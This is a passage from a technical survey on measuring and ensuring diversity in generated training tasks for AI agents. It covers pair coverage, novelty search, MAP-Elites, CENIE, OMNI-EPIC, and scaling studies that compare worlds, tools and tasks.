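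*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the same measure to training data:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values that occur / combinations of t values that are possible

Ten yes-or-no features form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings, which makes 180 in total. Trying every combination of all ten features would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tasks. But one task covers 45 of the 180 settings at once, so far fewer tasks are enough. As Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, the minimum is six. Testers call such a set a covering array. Here is one, with the features labelled A to J:

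| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every feature is 1 in task 1 and in two of the other five tasks. There are exactly ten ways to choose two tasks from five, so each of the ten features gets a different pair of tasks. Any two features are both 1 in task 1. Because their pairs differ, each feature is 1 in some task where the other is 0. Their pairs cover at most four of tasks 2 to 6, so both features are 0 in at least one task. Any two features therefore take all four combinations of values across the six tasks.

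N tasks can cover all pairs of up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) yes-or-no features. Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Six tasks are enough for 10 features, and ten are enough for 126.

The developer should remove any impossible combinations from the denominator. Excluding them makes finding the smallest covering array NP-hard, but this hardly matters for a set of 1,000 generated tasks, which is far larger than the minimum.

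Serra and colleagues point out that if two features have the same value in every test, the settings (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur. A set with full pair coverage therefore can't contain two listed features that always match or always differ.

### Finding the confounded pair

The overall percentage can still hide a problem. Suppose the tasks have 100 features with two values each, and only industry and tool are matched. Of 19,800 possible pair settings, 19,798 occur, so coverage is 99.99%. The missing 0.01% is as easy to overlook as the small fall in the Vendi Score in the same situation. But a program can list the two missing settings, "library with email" and "clinic with database", and a reviewer can then see at once which shortcut their absence would allow.

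Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, also report the lowest coverage of any pair of features. In one example, four tests of four yes-or-no features cover 19 of the 24 pair settings, or 79%. The lowest coverage is 50%, for two features whose values match each other in all four tests. With 100 features and one such pair, the lowest coverage would also be 50%.

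Large sets don't necessarily cover all pairs of values. Kuhn and colleagues measured the coverage of more than 7,000 tests that engineers had carefully prepared for spacecraft software. For 18% of the pairs of variables, at least one combination of values never occurred.

A developer who compares a training set with real use doesn't have to decide which combinations are possible. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* uses the share of combinations in one set that are absent from another. If real work includes every combination, 50% of those combinations are absent from the matched set and 0% from the crossed set. As with diversity shift and correlation shift, the developer needs a sample of real tasks.

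Pair coverage can miss shortcuts that use two features at once. Suppose library tasks need email in the morning and the database in the afternoon, while clinic tasks need the reverse. Every combination of industry and time, industry and tool, and time and tool occurs, so pair coverage is complete. Yet an agent can work out the tool from the industry and the time without reading the request. Counting triples would show the problem, because only four of the eight possible triples occur.

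### How often must a combination occur?

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a combination of inputs that occurs only once in the training data may have no noticeable effect, because trained models learn from repetition. In software testing, by contrast, one test is enough to find a fault, because the fault usually appears every time the right combination occurs. In a pilot study with several classical machine-learning methods, they found that uneven frequencies of combinations sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it, and that adding more data didn't always remove the effect.

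Pair coverage doesn't measure how often each pair appears. Changing only two of the 1,000 matched tasks raises both pair coverage and the geometric score to their values for the fully crossed set. With those two tasks, α is well below the level that the maze agents with ordinary training needed.

Li, Wu and colleagues found that frequency mattered much less for FAC. Weighting each feature by how often it occurred gave a toxicity score of 61.7, compared with 62.6 when one occurrence was enough to count the feature as covered. This is likely because a text about burglary adds a missing topic and few other texts teach the opposite, whereas a task that penalises a shortcut has to offset hundreds of tasks that reward it.

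It is therefore better to report how often the rarest setting of each pair occurs than whether it occurs at all. In the six-task array above, every setting of every pair appears in at least one task. If one of the ten features determines the right action and an agent relies on another instead, the two features differ in at least two of the six tasks, so the shortcut fails on at least a third of them. Repeating the array throughout a larger set would keep α at a third or higher, provided that each of these failures lowers the reward.

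With 1,000 tasks, a developer can get a similar result by flipping a coin for every feature of every task and telling the generator to follow the outcome. Each combination of settings for two features then occurs in about a quarter of the tasks, and a shortcut that infers one feature from another fails on about half. But the generator still makes every choice the coin flips don't cover, and may, for example, put the row with the right answer last in all 1,000 databases.

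## How do agent behaviour and an archive show that a task is new?

Coverage counts only the features someone has listed. Researchers can also compare tasks by running an agent on them and looking at what it does. Two tasks with different stories, tools and databases may both require only looking up one record and reporting it. A log of the agent's actions would show this similarity even if nobody had listed it. Researchers usually keep such logs in an archive and measure how far the behaviour in each candidate task is from the behaviour in the tasks already kept.

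### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The idea comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly alters candidate designs at random and keeps the more promising ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved controllers for simulated robots and kept those that behaved least like earlier ones, without rewarding progress towards any goal. They call this novelty search. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

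ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour in the archive or the current population. A candidate enters the archive if its score exceeds a threshold. Some versions add randomly chosen candidates instead, as *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) notes.

In one experiment, a robot had to get through a maze with dead ends close to the goal. A search that selects for closeness to the goal tends to get stuck in those dead ends. Novelty search found successful robots in significantly fewer attempts, without using the goal.

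The same score works for tasks. Suppose a developer describes each task by the number of tool calls made and the number of records changed in a successful run. The archive starts with five tasks, at (2, 0), (3, 0), (2, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1). Let k be 3 and the threshold be 2.

- Candidate P is at (3, 1). Its three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1 and 1.41, so it scores 1.14 and stays out.
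- Candidate Q is at (6, 4). Its three nearest neighbours are all at distance 5, so it scores 5 and enters.
- An exact copy of Q then arrives. Its distances are 0, 5 and 5, so it scores 3.33 and enters as well.
- A second copy has distances 0, 0 and 5, scores 1.67 and stays out.

Averaging over several neighbours can therefore let duplicates in. With k = 1, the first copy would have scored 0.

Choosing the distance is harder. Lehman and Stanley say that it must fit the domain, and *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) reports that experimenters typically define it from domain knowledge. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that the most challenging part of the method is describing behaviour in a form that can be compared, and that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. An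 agent that can write and run its own code can behave in far more ways than a maze robot, which has a limited number of places to end up, and most of the differences between the agent's behaviours don't matter.

### Filling a map

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replace the distance with a grid. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. The user chooses a few descriptors, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell.
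2. The program generates some random candidates, runs them and puts each in its cell.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, alters the candidate there and runs the altered version.
4. It keeps the new candidate if its cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant. Then it returns to step 3.

Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the number that can be filled. In the example above, the developer might divide tool calls into 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, and changed records into 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8, which makes nine cells. If each call can change at most one record, no task can change six records in four calls, so only eight cells can be filled. The five original tasks fill two of them, or 25%. Q fills a third cell and raises coverage to 37.5%. P falls in a filled cell and can only replace the task already there, so it does not raise coverage, and neither do copies of Q.

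MAP-Elites also needs less computation than novelty search, since it looks up one cell for each candidate, while novelty search has to find each candidate's nearest neighbours. Mouret and Clune tested it on small neural networks, using a grid of 512 × 512 cells. It covered the most of the grid, significantly more than a variant of novelty search. Random sampling came second, and they could not explain why it beat the novelty search variant. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

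The descriptors determine which kinds of variety the program searches for. In earlier work on soft robots, the search rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, whatever the researchers tried. Mouret and Clune address this by making the amount of bone a dimension of the map, so the program searches for the best robot at every level of bone.

A developer who suspected the dates in INVOICE could do the same, with one dimension for whether the correct invoice is the newest. If the other descriptors have 50 combinations, the map has 100 cells, and 50 of them require an older invoice. A full map would have a distinguishing share α of 50% for the newest-file rule. Novelty search doesn't guarantee that share, because the first few tasks with an older invoice would score higher, but their advantage would shrink as more of them entered the archive.

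### From level settings to agents' rankings

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) applied these ideas to training environments. Its agents are two-legged figures that walk across obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A list of numbers, such as stump height and gap width, defines each course. POET makes new courses by changing these numbers at random. It drops courses that are too hard or too easy for the current agents, and gives priority to the most novel of the rest. It measures novelty as the distance between the lists of numbers, so a course's novelty does not depend on what agents do in it.

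Comparing courses by their settings can be misleading. The settings leave some details to chance, so two courses with identical settings can be very different to walk across. Courses with different settings may also require the same gait. Generated office tasks have settings too, such as the number of files in a folder, and sets A and B of INVOICE have the same values for all of them.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, compare courses by how they rank agents. They reason that a new kind of challenge should change which agents do well. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first where there are high stumps to step over. The measure has three steps:

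1. Run every current and archived agent on the course and record the scores.
2. Clip very low and very high scores to fixed bounds, because differences among agents that fail outright, or among agents that have already mastered the course, say little about what remains to learn.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, and rescale these to run from −0.5 to 0.5.

The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of agent ranks, and a course's novelty is its mean distance to the five nearest courses. With three agents, a flat course might give (0.5, 0, −0.5) and a course with stumps (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If the agents rank in the same order on a longer flat course, its distance from the first is 0, even if the two courses have very different settings.

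This measure needs no knowledge of obstacle courses. In a direct test, POET produced courses as varied and as hard with it as with the original hand-designed measure, but needed about 82% more computation. Wang, Lehman and colleagues also counted how many new courses passed the difficulty filter and were eventually solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET but was still rising at 60,000 in the enhanced version. The enhanced version also had a much richer way of generating terrain, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new measure alone.

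The computation required is the main obstacle to using this measure for language-model agents. A full run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, even for a simple figure in a two-dimensional world. The measure also needs a population of different agents, whereas most of the pipelines in earlier sections train only one.

### Comparing what one agent does

*Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) introduces DIPLR, a method that uses a single agent. DIPLR runs the current agent on each level and records every pair of state and action, meaning the situation the agent was in and what it did there. The distance between two levels is the earth mover's distance between their collections of pairs. A new level's novelty is its distance to the nearest level in the store, so an exact copy scores about 0.

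Training on high-regret levels alone can be wasteful, because two levels may both have high regret but be nearly identical, so training on one makes the other redundant. DIPLR therefore selects levels for both regret and diversity. This combination worked best in tests, but the researchers were surprised to find that diversity alone worked better than regret alone.

Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out two weaknesses of DIPLR. First, its distance takes a lot of computation and must be calculated for every pair of levels. Second, DIPLR uses only the levels currently in the store, so a level can count as new even if the agent has already practised the same behaviour on levels that have since been removed.

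Their own method, CENIE, compares each level with the agent's accumulated experience:

1. Keep a long list of the agent's recent state–action pairs from all training levels, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the list. This is a sum of bell-shaped clouds that together give a probability density p, high where the agent has often been and low where it has rarely been. Try several numbers of clouds and keep the one that separates the data into the clearest clusters.
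3. Run the current agent on the candidate level without training it, and record its state–action pairs x₁, …, x_T.
4. Compute the novelty of the level, the negative mean log-likelihood of those pairs:

novelty = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

The level scores 2.3 if every pair has density 0.1, and 6.9 if every pair has density 0.001. CENIE then ranks the stored levels once by novelty and once by regret, turns each ranking into probabilities, and samples training levels from the average of the two. Because old experience drops off the list, levels that exercise skills the agent hasn't used for a while become novel again, which helps prevent forgetting.

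Teoh and colleagues added CENIE to the two regret-based methods from the maze experiments, robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL, and ran each version five times. They trained agents on small mazes and tested them on eight mazes designed by people. Adding novelty improved ACCEL on all eight and level replay on seven. On a much larger maze of 51 × 51 squares, it raised level replay's success rate from under 10% to nearly 50% but made little difference to ACCEL. In the walking domain, ACCEL with novelty beat plain ACCEL on five of six test courses and tied on the sixth.

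The third benchmark was a driving game with 20 test tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The two CENIE rows and the regret row all use level replay:

| How the program chose training tracks | Mean return on the test tracks |
|---|---|
| At random | 214 |
| By regret | 392 |
| By CENIE's novelty alone | 465 |
| By regret and DIPLR's diversity | 499 |
| By regret and CENIE's novelty | 553 |

When added to level replay, novelty alone beat regret in most of the mazes, but in the walking domain ACCEL did worse with novelty alone than with regret alone. Regret in these experiments is an estimate based on the agent's own predictions of reward, so some of novelty's advantage may come from weaknesses in that estimate.

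Teoh and colleagues also measured how much of the state-action space the walking agents reached. They projected the state-action pairs onto a plane, divided it into cells and counted the occupied cells. Adding novelty raised coverage from 43.4% to 55.3% for level replay and from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL. The ACCEL agents had lower coverage but did better on the test courses. Teoh and colleagues suggest this is because ACCEL starts with easy courses and makes them harder in small steps. So more varied experience helped within each method, but coverage can't be used to rank different methods.

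A language-model agent's state is a long text of instructions, tool results and earlier actions. Using CENIE on such agents would require an encoder to turn these states into numbers before fitting a density to them. Even in the driving game, Teoh and colleagues used features that a neural network extracted from the images, rather than the raw images. An encoder for text would bring the same uncertainty about what it leaves out.

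### Asking a model whether a task is interesting

A distance can be large for trivial reasons. An agent could learn endless tasks that involve kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different spots, and someone has to decide which are worth training on. *OMNI* (2023) argues that "interesting" and "worthwhile" are too hard to define, let alone quantify, and leaves the judgment to a language model that has learned human notions of both from its training text.

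Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, built a full task generator around this idea. Its archive holds tasks as a description in ordinary language plus the code of the environment, and marks whether an agent has learned each one. The steps are:

1. Pick a task from the archive at random and retrieve the most similar ones by embedding, including failed ones.
2. Show these to a language model and ask for a new task that is both learnable and interesting.
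3. Have a model write the environment's code, including the reward.
4. Retrieve the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and ask a model whether the new task is interesting by comparison. Discard it if not.
5. Train an agent on the task, starting from the agent that learned the most similar archived task.
6. Run a generated check for success. If the agent has failed, revise the environment and try again, up to a limit. Then add the task to the archive as learned or failed.

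Step 4 adds a second check because the model in step 2 sees only a small part of the archive. In one run with a simulated wheeled robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. The labels in the archive are not very reliable, because when 50 people judged whether agents had succeeded, they agreed with the generated checks only 72.7% of the time.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one that neither requested interesting tasks nor checked whether tasks were interesting. To measure diversity, they embedded each task's description and code, projected the embeddings onto two dimensions and counted the filled cells of a grid, much as in MAP-Elites. Over three runs of each version, the full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version. Over five runs of each, it also produced significantly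 more tasks that were learnable, eventually solved and interesting.

The second result is partly circular, because a model decides whether each task is interesting, and only the full system and the version without an archive asked a model for interesting tasks. The grid is a more independent measure, but it reduces each task to two numbers derived from an embedding. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task and say they have no evidence about generalization across tasks.

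A judge of interestingness could do harm by rejecting tasks that change only incidental features. Their example of a change that is not worth a new task is moving a ball slightly, but in CoinRun, moving the coin stopped agents from learning the wrong goal. The 200 altered tasks in set B of INVOICE differ from tasks in set A only in two dates, so a model that compared them would probably discard them as repeats. None of these experiments tested whether that happens.

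The archive also leads the generator to avoid tasks similar to those an agent has failed. After an agent failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks no longer involved pushing objects. This keeps tasks learnable, but it could also exclude tasks where a shortcut the agent has learned doesn't work, because the agent fails those too.

Several recent generators for language-model agents use success rates instead of novelty. *GenEnv* (2025) trains its generator to write tasks that the agent solves at close to a target rate, and the tasks grow harder as the agent improves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* gives its generator a written summary of the skills the agent has shown on the previous task and overall. Like learnability, a target success rate gives low priority to tasks that an agent relying on a shortcut always fails.

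*GRADUS* (2026) builds its curriculum from the environment. For each action, it lists the conditions under which an agent may use it and the consequences of each possible outcome, then writes tasks to teach the resulting behaviours. With this curriculum, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 59% to 89% on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The paper also warns that verification is a "hidden curriculum selector". Discarding tasks that fail a validity check makes the data more accurate, but it also determines which behaviours the agent practises. Similarly, if an archive's entry conditions always exclude one kind of task, the archive will never contain it, and novelty scores can't make up for the loss.

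### Robot tasks that all start the same way

Comparing tasks by their text and by agent behaviour can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tasks. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks from GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA, three generators that use language models to write tasks for simulated robots.

Their text score is high when the embeddings of the task descriptions are dissimilar. To measure diversity in behaviour, they trained a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next from its current observation and action. They collected 40 episodes for each group of tasks, trained the world model on 10, 20 or all 40 of them, and measured its prediction error on the full 40. If the tasks are similar, 10 episodes are enough to predict the rest, but if they are varied, the error starts high and falls as the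 model trains on more episodes.

| Group of tasks | Text score, MiniLM | Text score, Llama 3.1 | Error after 10 episodes | Error after 40 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim, placement | 0.55 | 0.12 | 245.0 | 29.5 |
| GenSim, assembling | 0.53 | 0.20 | 105.4 | 29.6 |
| GenSim, stacking | 0.49 | 0.23 | 115.0 | 24.5 |
| GenSim, piles | 0.42 | 0.26 | 68.3 | 14.5 |
| RoboGen, table-top | 0.88 | 0.22 | 16.2 | 6.4 |
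| RoboGen, ground | 0.78 | 0.24 | 45.8 | 14.5 |
| BBSEA, table-top | 1.22 | 0.24 | 561.6 | 87.9 |
| BBSEA, drawer | 0.37 | 0.27 | 402.4 | 69.6 |

The two encoders in the table rank GenSim's four groups in exactly opposite orders. The world model's ranking has the same first and last groups as MiniLM's. All the tasks in the piles group involve pushing pellets to a given spot, while the placement tasks involve different objects and ways of placing them.

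RoboGen's task descriptions are more varied than GenSim's by MiniLM's score, but its prediction errors are the lowest in the table. Errors from different simulators may not be on the same scale, but the relative drop in error also suggests that RoboGen's data is more repetitive. Going from 10 episodes to 40 cut the error by a factor of 2.5 to 3.2 for RoboGen, and by 3.6 to 8.3 for the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to RoboGen's design, in which all the trajectories for a given task start from the same initial state. The descriptions did not reveal this incidental feature. The low error showed only that something was repetitive, so the researchers had to look at how RoboGen works to find the cause.

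Chen and colleagues then trained a robot policy on each group and tested it with changed scenes, colours and starting positions. The policies trained on the RoboGen and BBSEA groups failed completely, while those trained on GenSim's groups scored between 0.08 and 0.32, where 1 is success. For RoboGen, they blame the fixed starting state and poor-quality solutions. BBSEA had the highest prediction errors, though, so varied behaviour was not enough for generalization either.

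### Noise, and what the whole archive shares

Random noise is unpredictable, so it looks new every time. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that CENIE has this weakness, which researchers call the noisy TV problem, after an agent that seeks novelty and ends up watching static. In generated office tasks, the noise could be session codes, timestamps or shuffled search results. If an encoder represents these, a task that returns a new random code with every call will keep scoring as novel. Chen and colleagues' world model is partly protected, because more training data doesn't make true noise predictable. But their last test includes only episodes that the model has trained on, so a large enough model could memorise the noise.

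Scores based on behaviour also depend on the agent. A maze that is new to an agent that always turns left may be familiar to one that explores, and the same maze will score differently after the agent has gained more experience. A developer can therefore compare two sets of tasks by their novelty scores only if both sets were scored using the same agent with the same past experience.

A more serious problem for finding incidental features is that novelty measures only how a task differs from the archive. A feature that a candidate task shares with every archived task adds nothing to the distances between them, so it never lowers the candidate's novelty score. All 1,000 tasks in set A of INVOICE could enter an archive as new because their suppliers and layouts differ, even though the correct invoice is the newest in every task.

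An archive may reject a new kind of task even if a descriptor records the feature that makes it new. Suppose the five archived tasks from the start of this section get a third descriptor, which is 0 if the right answer is the newest item and 1 if it is an older one. All five tasks have 0. Someone then submits a copy of the task at (2, 0), changed only so that the right answer is an older item. Its three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1.41 and 1.41, so it scores 1.28, compared with 0.67 for an unchanged copy. That is still below the threshold of 2, so the task is not added, even though it is the only one of the six in which taking the newest item fails.

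### The newest invoice, with two different agents

Whether behaviour can separate sets A and B depends on the agent. An agent that always opens the newest invoice lists the folder, sorts by date and fetches the top file in both sets. An agent that follows the description fetches the newest file in every task of set A, but an older one in 200 tasks of set B.

Suppose each run has ten steps, and the runs differ only in which file the agent opens. The log must record whether that file was the newest, since the file name alone would not show this. A density model trained on set A might give "opens the newest" a probability of 99% and "opens an older one" 1%. By CENIE's formula, that step contributes 0.01 if the agent opens the newest file and 4.61 if it opens an older one. The average over ten steps therefore differs by 0.46.

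| Agent | Extra novelty of an altered task | Extra regret of an altered task |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens the newest file | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the description | 0.46 | 0 |

Novelty rises only for the agent that has not learned the shortcut. The altered tasks look like all the others to the agent that has learned it, so novelty gives no reason to train that agent on them. Regret does rise for that agent, and only for that agent, because it loses its reward on every altered task.

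Enhanced POET's ranking can also separate the two sets if the population includes both kinds of agent. Both earn 1 on every task in set A, so they tie. On the altered tasks, one earns 1 and the other 0, so the ranking changes and the tasks count as new. But if all the agents have trained on set A and learned to take the newest file, they all earn 0 on the altered tasks and tie again. POET's difficulty filter would then reject those 200 tasks as too hard, although each has the highest possible regret.

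## Which kinds of diversity predict success on unseen tasks?

The most direct way to find out which kinds of diversity help is to train agents on task sets that differ in only one respect, then test them on unfamiliar tasks. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results largely agree that once a set is large, adding new worlds and tools raises success rates more than adding more tasks of a familiar kind. These experiments measured how often agents succeeded, but not what goals the agents were pursuing when they did.

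### When is an environment new?

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, needed a rule for when two environments count as different. They describe an environment by four parts:

- its tools, including the type of every input and output;
- its data schema, meaning the kinds of records it holds and their fields;
- its dynamics, meaning how each call changes the state and what the agent sees afterwards;
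- the interface of its reward check.

A program turns this description into a hash, a short code that stays the same as long as the description does. This hash is the environment's structural signature, and an environment counts as new only if its signature is new. In one domain, 2,048 generated environments had 256 distinct signatures.

New problem text, random seeds and starting data leave the signature unchanged, so they count as content. Two signatures can belong to the same world, such as a code repository, app or website, so the team counts worlds separately. For a coding agent, an unfamiliar repository is a new world. The same repository with a test runner that reports errors in another format is a new structure, and another bug report for the same repository and runner is a new task. Sets A and B of INVOICE differ only in content, so by this rule they use the same environments.

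The main experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The default was 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 attempts at each pairing of a task with an environment. The team varied one of these at a time, using 8 to 256 environments, 320 to 10,240 tasks, or 1 to 32 attempts. Every run that varied environments or tasks used 256,000 pairings and 1,000 updates, so more varied sets did not mean more training. An agent with 256 environments visited each one only 1,000 times, compared with 32,000 times for an agent with 8. More environments still helped most, followed by more tasks and then more attempts. This order held in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and domain.

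To separate the effects of worlds and structures, the team fixed the number of environments at 64 and varied the mix of the two. Coding agents trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of tasks in unseen repositories, while agents trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. For agents that operate apps, the same change raised success from 28.1% to 36.5%. The gains shrank with each doubling. Going from four repositories to eight added only 0.9 points, and the two results' confidence intervals overlap slightly.

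### What doubling each ingredient buys

He and colleagues turn each success rate into a loss, L = −ln(success rate), and fit

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

Here D is the number of worlds, tasks or whatever else varies, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as D grows. Doubling D multiplies the rest of the loss by 2^(−α), which for worlds is 2^(−0.44), or about 0.74.

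The table applies this to a hypothetical agent that succeeds 30% of the time, with L∞ at about its fitted value of 0.10. The agent's loss is 1.20, of which 1.10 can shrink. Doubling the number of worlds cuts that 1.10 to 0.81, which lowers the loss to 0.91 and raises the success rate to 40%.

| What doubles | Exponent α | Fall in the reducible loss | Success rate, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% | 40% |
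| Structures | 0.28 | 18% | 36% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% | 36% |
| Attempts at each pairing | 0.11 | 7% | 33% |
| Content only | 0.07 | 5% | 32% |

The gaps look much larger when the goal is to halve the reducible loss, which takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. That is about 5 times as many worlds, 12 times as many structures, or 13 to 18 times as many tasks. It would take about 550 times as many attempts.

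The difference between structures and tasks is too small for the data to resolve. A generated environment cost $4.10 and a generated task $0.18, so where the exponents are about equal, money is better spent on tasks. But with a small pool of environments, extra tasks brought almost no gain. In mathematics and code, where the only environment is a Python server, structure had a higher exponent, 0.41.

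Variety kept helping after the structures reached full pair coverage. The team described each structure by four factors, such as tool family and output format. Agents trained on 16 environments that included every option of every factor reached 27.8%. They reached 31.6% with 48 environments that included every pair of options (full pair coverage), and 34.5% with 256 sampled environments. Full pair coverage is therefore a minimum to aim for and doesn't mean that a set is varied enough.

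The team also mixed generated data with real data. In an equal mixture, an environment from the Agent World Model pipeline was worth about 0.71 of a real one, a generated task 0.54 and a generated attempt 0.34. Performance fell 5% below that of real data alone when the mixture reached about 9.4 generated environments per real one, 3.4 generated tasks per real task or 1.4 generated attempts per real attempt.

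### Does it matter how one counts tasks?

Counting distinct tasks requires a rule for duplicates. The default rule used embeddings, which may miss some differences between tasks, so He and colleagues repeated the fit with five other rules. One counted every task, and one used a different encoder. Another treated two tasks as the same if their reference solutions made the same kinds of tool calls, and another if their reward checks had the same structure. The last relied on human judgment. The number of distinct tasks ranged from 6,120 to 10,240 depending on the rule, but the exponent ranged only from 0.238 to 0.261.

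The exponent may be stable partly because of arithmetic. If a rule removes the same fraction of tasks from every set, it multiplies D by a constant c. Since (cD)^(−α) = c^(−α) × D^(−α), only K changes. So the stable exponent makes the conclusion about tasks more trustworthy, but the rules can still disagree about which tasks are duplicates.

Three people judged whether the two tasks in each of 500 pairs needed materially different skills. The rule based on tool calls matched the majority verdict for 87.2% of pairs, the embedding rule for 80.4%, and counting every task as distinct for 68.0%. A developer who wants to remove duplicates would therefore do better to compare solutions than instructions.

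He et al. make claims only about the order of the exponents, not their values. On a Llama model, the exponents were 0.02 to 0.05 lower. The exponent for worlds is based on only one to eight worlds in most domains. Nobody has checked any of these results on frontier models. Tests of web agents used new tasks on the same five websites as in training, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar sites. The low exponent for content comes only from mathematics and code, where a Python server holds little data that could vary.

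### Apps, databases and a moving optimum

That last limit matters, because Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, found that varying the data can help a good deal. Their generator, SynthAPI, writes apps, each a collection of Python functions that read and change a database. It has four controls:

- A, the number of apps;
- T, the number of instructions per app;
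- S, the number of different starting databases for each instruction;
- D, the number of batches of data in each database, where every batch after the first is there only as a distraction.

A set has A × T × S tasks. The team generated 458,752 tasks in 64 apps and trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections of these tasks. The models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful solutions, because reinforcement learning for every selection would have cost too much. For the scaling analysis, the team tested the models on AppWorld, a public benchmark of tasks across nine everyday apps, and on four new SynthAPI apps.

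The best way to divide a task budget depended on its size. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps worked best for 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks on. The team suggests that a model learns more from a small set when it concentrates on a few tools. The best number of starting databases per instruction also grew with the budget, from one at up to 512 tasks to two between 512 and 4,096, and four beyond that.

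A formula with two factors summarises the results:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other constants come from the fit. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with apps, databases and distracting data. The second is how close the agent gets to that ceiling as the number of instructions per app grows. An agent with few apps can therefore level off early even if it practises on more instructions. The team fitted the formula without the quarter of runs that used the most compute, then predicted those runs. The average error was 0.0285 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. Because the formula multiplies A, S and D together, doubling any of them has the same predicted effect, so the formula can't be used to choose between them.

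The team also compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app and one database per instruction. The other had 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per instruction and more distracting data. Training on the second set instead of the first raised success on the harder AppWorld tasks from 38.4% to 45.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 53.0% to 56.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model, but only from 73.8% to 74.1% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Because the sets differ in several ways, the gains can't be attributed to any single difference.

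Under He and colleagues' rule, a new starting database counts only as new content, so the two studies' findings seem to conflict on its value. The most likely explanation is that their domains differ. An agent that searches a database has to handle whatever is in it, while a bare Python server contains little to search. The SynthAPI result is more relevant to generated office tasks.

### 12,000 varied tasks against 48,000 narrow ones

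*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 373 real tools for finance, medicine, biology, academic research and general use. Its generator calls tools and then writes a question whose answer follows from the results. The agent has access to between 15 and 50 of the tools in each task.

One series of runs kept the number of tasks at 12,000 and widened the pool of tools from one subject area to four. The other increased the number of tasks from 12,000 to 48,000, all of them web research with only a search tool and a browsing tool. The agents trained on 12,000 varied tasks consistently beat those trained on 48,000 narrow ones across the unfamiliar benchmarks.

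Several hundred tools would be expected to teach more than two, so a second comparison is more useful. It used two series of tasks, both of which began with finance and grew from 12,000 to 48,000 tasks. One series added only new combinations of finance tools, while the other also added tools from the other areas. The number of distinct combinations grew about equally in both. Performance improved with both series, but the gains with finance tools alone were smaller and levelled off sooner. Adding new kinds of tools therefore helped more than adding new combinations of old ones, and counting distinct combinations would not have revealed the difference.

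Narrow training can make an agent worse at other tasks. WebExplorer-8B, which specializes in web research, scored 17.8% on a benchmark of medical-records tasks, while its base model scored 38.4%. The full DIVE agent scored 57.3%.

### Balance can matter more than completeness

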